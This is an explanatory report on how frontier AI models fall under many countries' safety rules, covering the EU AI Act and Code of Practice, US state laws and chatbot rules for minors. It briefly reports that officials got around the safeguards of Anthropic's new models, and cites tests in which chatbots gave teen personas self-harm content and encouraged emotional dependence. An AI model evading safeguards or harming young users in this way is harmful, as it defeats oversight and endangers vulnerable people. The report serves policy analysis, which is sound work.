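# Setting Safety Standards for Frontier AI Models Used in Many Countries

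## How one AI model comes under many countries' rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and people in most countries use them through chat apps or other companies' software. Safety standards for frontier models are the rules, tests and promises that governments and companies use to try to prevent the models from causing harm. A single release can reach users in all of these countries on the same day, but laws, languages and ideas of what counts as harm differ between countries.

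A model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A jurisdiction is any country, bloc or state with the power to make and enforce its own rules, such as the European Union or California.

### The layers of an AI product

A provider trains a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. After training, the provider uses the same weights to answer a student in Lyon and a shopkeeper in Nairobi.

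Neither of them deals with the bare model, though. Singapore AISI, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), calls the model the "core engine" and the system the complete product around it. (The institute is Singapore's government-backed body for testing AI.) A consumer chatbot has roughly these layers, from the bottom up:

| Layer | What it does | Can it differ by country? |
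|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Holds the knowledge, the skills and the refusals it learned in training | Hardly; providers normally ship one model everywhere |
| Provider's instructions | Text placed ahead of each conversation that tells the model how to behave | Yes, by changing the wording |
| Filters | Separate programs that check requests and answers and stop some of them | Yes |
| App | Screens, languages, tools, warnings, a button for reporting problems | Yes |
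| Account rules | Who may sign up, from what age and from which countries, and what gets an account suspended | Yes |

Frontier training is so expensive that a separate model for a country like Kenya is unrealistic, so providers generally offer the same model in many countries. If that model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can do so everywhere unless a safeguard, meaning anything that keeps a model from causing harm, prevents it. Some safeguards, such as trained refusals, are in the bottom layer, while filters, age checks and account monitoring are in higher layers, where a provider can strengthen or loosen them one country at a time.

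Anthropic's June 2026 release illustrates what the upper layers can do. The company released Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which it did not design for general use. CMOtech UK reported that the two shared the same core model and differed mainly in their safeguards. Prompts to Fable 5 passed through classifiers, which are small models that sort requests into categories. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reported that these flagged cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with attempts to copy the model or build cutting-edge AI. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) explained that in most such cases an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and a message told the user about the switch. Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions were affected on average. The company divided its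 users by type of customer, but the same method could be used to divide them by country.

Providers decide partly for themselves how far to adapt a model to each country. OpenAI has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to change language and tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. The policy also requires models to refuse some requests in every country, including requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. If a country's law forces OpenAI to leave something out, the company promises to tell the user, in each response, what type of information is missing and why.

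OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for its models' behaviour, bars localisation from overriding its more important principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government can therefore legislate some content out of the product, and the promised notice is the user's protection. That promise covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The company encourages but does not require outside developers to do the same.

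All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on its own computers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. The download contains only the bottom layer, without any filters or age limits the provider uses in its own app.

### One release, three countries

When an American company wants to offer a new model in France, Kenya and Japan, the US government is the first that can impose requirements on it. Federal testing of unreleased models rests largely on voluntary agreements with companies, but the government can also restrict exports. Within days of the Fable 5 release, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards. The order forced a shutdown (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security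 risks*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, following a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). For more than two weeks, a US government decision determined whether people in other countries could use the models.

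Most phone users get the product through an app store. Apple and Google have their own review rules and age ratings, and either company can remove an app from one country's store while leaving it in the others. A regulator that struggles to reach a foreign AI company may therefore find it easier to act through the app store. This restricts access only partly, because people can usually still use the same chatbot through a website.

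The model also comes under the laws of the places where its users live. For the user in France, the main AI law is the EU's AI Act. It puts duties on any provider that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company has its head office, and adds further duties for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those duties. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 covers the personal details that Kenyans type into a chatbot, though it was not written with frontier models in mind. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that relies on companies' cooperation and sets no fines.

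These governments do not have equal influence over the provider. The EU can threaten it with large fines and the loss of a market it badly wants. A country with fewer paying customers may have little leverage beyond threatening to block the service, which would hurt its own citizens first.

Other companies that build on the model bring in further rules. A bank in Nairobi might use it in a customer-service chat, with its own instructions and filters, and the bank is then responsible under Kenyan banking and consumer law for what the chat does. The risk also changes with how the model is used. Singapore AISI points out that in a general-purpose model, a fabrication might be a false historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same weakness can produce a refund policy that does not exist, and in an agent, a system that takes actions by itself, it can pay out the wrong refund. A provider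 that tests only the bare model will not find that last failure. Business customers may also use contracts to request test results or notice before the model changes.

### Laws, standards, commitments and tests

People often use "safety standard" loosely for four things that have different force. For example, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the US road safety agency puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls and measures what happens to the bodies. This test produces a measurement, but somebody still has to decide how bad an injury is acceptable.

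A technical standard is a written specification of how to measure something or what result is good enough. Following it is optional until a law or contract makes it compulsory. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is close to a technical standard for AI. It gives voluntary guidelines for testing apps built on language models. A law, such as the AI Act, creates duties that companies can be punished for ignoring. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can usually break without a legal penalty. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were complying.

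The statement that a model "passed safety testing" may mean that the company met a standard set by a regulator, or that it ran a test of its own choosing and was satisfied with the result.

Governments can make their rules compatible in several ways. Harmonisation means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same. The EU did this with phone chargers, so new phones need a USB-C port in every member state. Under mutual recognition, the rules may differ, but each jurisdiction accepts the other's test results or approvals. EU countries recognise each other's driving licences, so a German driver can move to France without taking the French test. A global baseline is a minimum set of requirements that every participating jurisdiction applies and may add to. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, for example, requires health warnings to cover at least 30% of the main faces of a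 cigarette packet, and Australia requires far more.

How far a country's rule reaches depends on which layer of the product it covers. A rule about filters or sign-up ages can apply only in the country that made it, but a rule about the trained model affects users elsewhere because a provider normally has only one trained model. If the EU requires a change in how a provider trains its model and the provider complies, users in Kenya and Japan also get the changed model, whether or not their governments wanted it.

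### The safety institutes and the Network

Governments had little capacity to test frontier models themselves until late 2023. In November of that year, Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Japan launched one in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, leaders agreed to link the institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work that November.

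The British, American and international bodies all dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British body became the AI Security Institute (still AISI), and ministers directed it towards risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In December the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the international body was now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), coordinated by Britain. In October 2026 the American body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

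The second American renaming seems to have changed less than the first. The US Department of Commerce listed the new centre's tasks in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* on the creation of CAISI. The centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the current list in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre tests for demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Both lists also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". For anyone hoping for common international rules, that task probably matters more than the centre's name, because it means the American body in the Network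 has instructions to resist some of the rules that its fellow members might write.

CAISSI is also small for a country with so many of the leading providers. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported in November 2026. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried about political interference with its findings, though others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money. The British institute has also moved closer to the centre of government, and has been part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026.

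*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) lists the Network's ten members as of July 2026: Britain, France, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. France is represented both on its own and through the EU. Kenya is the only African member. China, home to the strongest open-weight models, is not a member, and neither is India, which announced its own safety institute in January 2025. The members run joint tests and have written some shared guidance on evaluation, but the Network does not license models and cannot stop a release.

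### The order of the work

Making one release safe for users in France, Kenya and Japan takes several steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Someone has to decide which harms need the same rule everywhere and which can be left to each country. The provider then has to work out what the European Union and the United States already require, followed by China, South Korea and other countries. Both steps have to be finished before it is clear what to test for ahead of release. The tests need a pass mark and have to work in the languages people use. Governments that want to run their own checks need access to the model before its public release. Those that cannot get access, or cannot afford the staff, have to decide when to accept another country's results. The work after release is to find harm and respond to it, often in several countries at once. Whether a single global baseline is feasible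 depends on how much of this work governments can agree to do together.

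## Choosing which harms need the same rule everywhere

Governments find common rules slow to negotiate, and each one takes a decision away from national parliaments, so they need a way to tell which harms justify one. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Does the harm cross borders?
2. Do nearly all legal systems already condemn it?
3. Does it depend on local law, language or the user's age?
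4. Which layer of the product can prevent it?

The case for a common rule is strong when a harm crosses borders and nearly every country condemns it, because a gap in one country's rules endangers people elsewhere. If countries agree that something is harmful but the right response varies with age, language or law, they can share the rule and fill in the details themselves. If they disagree about whether it is harmful, the rule should stay local.

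A common rule for the trained model affects users everywhere, so it should cover only what almost everyone condemns.

| Harm | Crosses borders? | Condemned nearly everywhere? | Depends on law, language or age? | Layer that can prevent it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Trained model, filters, account rules | Common rule |
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, though many governments carry them out | Partly: who may test whose systems | Trained model, filters, account rules | Common rule with local detail |
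| Sexual images of children | Yes | Yes | Only at the edges | Trained model, filters, account rules | Common rule |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Rarely | Yes | Yes: age, language, helplines | All layers | Common rule with local detail |
| Wrong medical advice | Rarely | In general, but standards differ | Yes: drug names, prescription rules | Trained model for medical facts, instructions and app for local ones | Common rule with local detail |
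| Election falsehoods | Sometimes | No | Yes | Instructions, filters | Local rule only |
| Criticism of a government | Rarely | No; many constitutions protect it | Yes | Instructions, filters | Local rule only |

Biological weapons are an easy case for a shared rule, because nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans them and a pathogen released in one country can reach the rest. Cyberattacks spread just as easily, because a hospital in Lyon and a bank in Nairobi often run the same software. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. But defenders need much the same help as attackers, so governments can agree that a model should not help anyone break into a system without permission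 and still disagree about who qualifies for access as a defender.

Countries also differ on which sexual images of children they ban. Some ban drawings and wholly invented images, while others ban only images of real children. A provider can refuse the whole category everywhere with almost no effect on legitimate users, so the rule does not need to vary by country. Training a model to refuse is not enough by itself, as became clear when people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children.

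Harm from a model's answers about self-harm or medicine rarely crosses borders. These topics still need a common rule because the same model is used in many countries, so a dangerous flaw in it puts users in all of them at risk. The toxic dose of paracetamol is the same in Lyon and Nairobi, though the brand names and ambulance number differ.

It is harder to decide whether election falsehoods need the same rule everywhere. Foreign influence campaigns cross borders, which is an argument for acting together. But someone has to decide which statements are false, and in many countries that would be a government seeking re-election. Criticizing the government is also a crime in some countries and a constitutional right in others, so countries have no shared rule to adopt.

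### Four sets of rules for chatbots and minors

"Local detail" can involve a lot of work, as the rules for young users show. Much of the new law concerns companion chatbots, which maintain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, perhaps as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. General assistants such as ChatGPT can be used in the same way.

California has the most detailed rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill. Under its text (California Legislature, 2026), companies must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027,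 children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. When a company sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked, if that is safe for the child, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line, and it may do both.

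Australia's rules for companion chatbots focus more on the material the chatbots can produce than on the relationships users form with them. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, enforces codes that the industry drafted. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says that companion chatbots able to produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to it. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026, according to CADE's *Australia expands age verification rules to AI chatbots*, although eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says companies had until 27 June to introduce some of the age checks.

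The Italian Parliament's general AI law, *L 23.09.25, n.132* (2025), requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI of any kind. Italy's privacy regulator had already acted against Replika, an American companion app, under EU data protection law, ordering a block in February 2023 and imposing a €5 million fine in April 2025. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice of the fine, Replika had no age checks before the block, although its maker said it excluded minors, and the checks added later were still deficient.

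Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes China's rules, which took effect in July 2026. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors. Other companion services need a guardian's consent for children under 14 and must put every minor they identify into a special mode with time limits. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

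| | Chatbots covered | Age line | Main duty towards young users | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Those that can sustain a human-like relationship | 18 | Time limits, no simulated romance, crisis protocol | Lawsuits by prosecutors and by children who suffer harm |
| Australia | Those that can produce explicit, very violent or self-harm material | 18 | Age check before access to that material | Up to A$49.5 million per breach of a direction to comply |
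| Italy | All AI | 14 | Parental consent | Fines under EU privacy law |
| China | Those that offer ongoing emotional interaction | 18, with consent under 14 | No virtual partners or relatives, minor mode | Suspension, and fines of about $1,500 to $30,000 |

Despite their very different politics, California and China both restrict simulated romance with minors, limit time on chatbots and involve parents in a crisis. But rules differ between jurisdictions in ordinary cases. A chatbot that plays an affectionate but chaste boyfriend to a 15-year-old is illegal in China and will be hard to defend in California from next July, but the Australian codes do not seem to forbid it. In Italy, the same teenager is old enough to use it without a parent's consent. China's measures do not cover a homework helper with no emotional side, but Italy's consent rule does.

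Parental alerts also need local judgement. They can save a life, but sometimes the parent is the danger, and countries differ in what other help they can offer such a child.

### How often chatbots harm young users

Chatbot use is common among children and teenagers, at least in rich countries. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Only 8% had used a companion, which eSafety estimates represents around 200,000 children nationwide.

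Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people come to harm. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that published estimates differ widely. One AI developer found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages in a week, while the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. Both figures can be right, because the first measures possible emergencies among messages and the second measures how many people have ever sought company. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, 0.01% would still be 100,000 messages a day.

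Research on young people themselves gives more evidence of what the harm looks like than of how common it is. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites qualitative studies in which adolescents and young adults became emotionally attached to AI, slept badly and found it hard to cut down. Most studies measure use and mental health at a single moment, so they cannot separate cause from effect. The paper also describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If that holds elsewhere, chatbots may attract teenagers who are already troubled more than they cause the trouble, which makes a chatbot's response in a crisis more important.

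Tests of chatbot behaviour are more informative on that point. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which testers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time. The review also found that newer models had become much better at responding to explicit statements about suicide, though teenagers often hint instead.

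*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test for this. The team worked with 12 clinicians to write 106 scenarios, then had a language model play the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. A second language model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. The team copied conversations at key moments and continued each copy differently, so that the teenager accepted help in one and refused it in another. They also ran the conversations with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

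Without the instruction, chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. With it, they failed 24.9%. The improvement was very uneven:

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Missing or mishandling indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Poor response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

Clinicians designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the failure rates are not the odds that a real teenager gets a bad answer. Mock and colleagues also tested the models through developer access, so a company's own app, with its extra filters, might do better. The differences between the rows still help show which harms need a common rule. A few sentences of instructions removed most of the emotional dependence, and a provider can vary those sentences by country. The instructions did not improve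 recognition of hinted suicide risk, which probably needs better training or a separate detection system. Few countries acting alone could get a provider to make either change, so this harm belongs in a common rule.

A common rule should also not treat refusal as success. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), which examines how child-safety experts judge chatbots, points out that a reply can avoid all prohibited content and still be dismissive or unhelpful to a vulnerable child.

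### Local choice, the strictest rule or a floor

Letting each country set its own rules works well enough for political speech, and it means that people in Kenya, for example, don't have to follow rules made by a California legislature they didn't elect. It fails for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a service based wherever the rules are weakest.

National enforcement has had mixed results for minors. When eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned four companion services, none had meaningful age checks and three did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to crisis support. Character.AI then introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s, and Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether. But blocking Australian users does not protect a teenager in New Zealand. Enforcement is also slow. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante,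 fined Replika more than two years after blocking it, and noted a court challenge to the decision. Many countries have no regulator that could sustain such a case.

Applying the strictest country's rule everywhere would protect people in countries with weaker rules at no expense to those countries, and providers would need to build only one version. This is already the sensible policy for sexual images of children. But no country has the strictest rules on every aspect of minors' chatbot use. China is toughest on virtual partners, California has the most precise time limits, and Italy's consent rule covers the most products. A provider that combined these rules would require a parent's permission before a 13-year-old in Nairobi could get help with algebra, and might end the lesson after an hour.

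The more serious objection is that such a rule can export censorship. The article of China's measures that bans content encouraging suicide also bans content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values". A provider that adopted the whole article as its global standard would impose Chinese political limits on all its users. Democracies can overreach as well. Lecher reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a California social media law signed on the same day as SB 1119, arguing that the law would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences".

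The usual reply is to keep the common list short and specific. A government can stretch "do not produce extremist content" to cover its critics much more easily than "do not encourage a child to harm themselves." Content that only one country bans should stay in the upper layers, where a provider can limit the restriction to that country and tell users about it. These steps reduce the danger but don't remove it, because once a company has built filters that work by topic and country, a government can always ask it to filter another topic.

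A minimum standard avoids most of these problems, because countries need to agree only on the shared rules and can add their own. For minors, it could require providers to prevent sexual conversations with children and encouragement of self-harm, recognise indirect signs of suicide risk in every language they offer, and give a helpline that works where the child lives. Each country would still set its own rules on age limits, time limits, non-sexual romance and parental alerts. The standard would bind companies in all the main regions. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had seven experts grade nine companies on safety, and the three that failed were American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and European (Mistral). It also found that several leading companies had weakened their promises to pause development near dangerous thresholds, some citing what competitors might do, an excuse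 that a legal minimum makes harder to use.

Critics of floors worry that countries won't go beyond them. *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a summary by the bar association Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio, offers some support for this worry, explaining that Italy's AI law adds no obligations beyond the European ones. California, by contrast, replaced its rules for minors with much stricter ones in less than a year. The earlier law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), required little more for known minors than a break reminder every three hours, a notice that the chatbot was AI and some limits on sexual content. It also stated that its duties added to those in any other law. A floor can therefore rise quickly if its text allows additions and legislators keep revising it.

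Companies can also do only what a minimum standard lists. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* argues that a companion chatbot can meet current rules, such as reminders that it is artificial, without any evidence that it recognises a suicidal user. The remedy is to define the minimum by results, such as the share of hinted suicide risks that a chatbot handles properly in repeated tests. SB 1119 partly does this by requiring companies to assess the risks to children before launch, explain themselves if they relied only on public benchmarks, and later submit to an outside audit. But the law requires them to "reasonably mitigate" the risks they find without setting a minimum score, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot that misses half of the hints is good enough.

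## Working out what the European Union and the United States require

Providers cannot wait for governments to agree on common rules, because some rules already apply. The EU has the most detailed rules for frontier models. The United States has no equivalent federal law. California and New York have written their own laws, while the White House relies mainly on companies' promises.

### The AI Act's duties

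The AI Act sorts models largely by training compute, the number of floating-point operations used to train them. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

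The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text of the duties for every such model. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model and give regulators the documents on request. They must also describe its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, such as a French bank that uses it in a customer-service chat. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training material. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk.

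The Act presumes that a model belongs to that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, keeps that figure. The provider of a model above this threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities do not justify the label (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. Providers have to notify the Commission while they are still developing such a model.

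Four more duties then apply under Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against intruders.

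The Act sets no numerical requirements for any of these duties. It doesn't specify which tests to run or how well a model must do in them, so providers turn to a separate Code of Practice for those details.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission over nine months, with comments from companies and campaign groups. It is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but a company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

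Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, concerns models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text. A provider first writes a framework that explains how it will judge and control the risks of its models, and must finalise it at least two weeks before release. It then assesses the model itself.

The provider first identifies the risks, which must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and manipulation of large groups or powerful people. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society. The Code's examples include public mental health and sexual images of children. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Weaker chatbots also mishandle suicidal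 teenagers, so a provider could argue that this harm falls outside the chapter. The provider then writes scenarios for each risk on its list, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

Next the provider analyses how serious each risk is. It looks at past incidents and at what rival models can do, tests its own model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate", which makes companies' estimates hard to compare. The Code generally requires outside evaluators as well. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a provider can do without them if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find suitable experts.

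The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must have defined measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might be finding common flaws in small programs, and a higher one breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or attackers get around a safeguard. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, reduce the risk and assess it again.

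Safeguards can include trained refusals, filters and access restricted to vetted users, and they must withstand people who try to defeat them. The provider must also protect the model's weights from theft. The attackers it must plan for include a group equivalent to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This security duty does not apply if a more capable open-weight model already exists, presumably because a thief could download that one instead.

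The last step is a report to the AI Office, due by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the provider justifies the release, gives all the relevant test results, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test so that officials can see what the model did. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one straight away. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

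The provider sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether to go ahead. Unlike a medicines regulator, the AI Office doesn't approve the product beforehand, and it may get the complete reasoning after the public has started using the model. The Code still improves on a purely private decision, because the provider has to give its reasons in writing to a regulator that can test the model itself.

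The Commission lists 21 organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, nor are big Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many of the 21 are small companies that probably have no model near 10²⁵ operations, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many providers carry out the steps above.

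### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order providers to reduce risks. Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) reports that the office can also restrict models' access to the market.

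Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €15 million, more than its entire annual turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

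The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that hasn't released a dangerous model. Among other grounds, it can fine a provider for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. When setting the amount, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

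On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, who founded a firm that represents AI providers, describes them from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the office very cooperative before August. It now expects providers to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

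It is less clear whether the office can check the answers. Just before the new powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These figures may not count exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large. A team of 36 could examine a few models closely but could not repeat every provider's tests for every release, so for now the EU depends heavily on what companies tell it.

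The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, but not the duties on models. News that the EU had delayed the Act may therefore have misled some providers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for high-risk systems built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. A French bank that uses a frontier model to assess loan applications has more time to prepare, but the model's provider does not. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

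### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that run computing clusters. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which contains neither requirement and has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Legislators trimmed it until it closely resembled the Californian law.

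Both laws target developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, act to reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the state. A catastrophe means roughly 50 or more deaths, or over $1 billion in damage. California also protects employees who warn the authorities about dangers, a protection that New York's legislators removed from RAISE.

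The company writes the framework itself, but California can fine it for not following it, so SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that cites the violation, may worry the company more.

Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea amid industry opposition, so companies only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS reported in mid-2026 that a newly approved Illinois bill, SB 315, does require them.

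| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations, or by Commission decision | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Company size | Any, with simpler reporting for small firms | Full duties above $500 million in revenue | Above $500 million in revenue |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by the model, loss of control | As in California |
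| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary if needed | Public, with redactions allowed | Public, with redactions allowed |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's rules are broader in most respects, but a provider that meets them does not automatically meet California's. Under the Code, a provider must publish a summary of its framework only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas California requires publication. The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. A sensible provider would run one set of tests to the European standard and write separate documents for each government.

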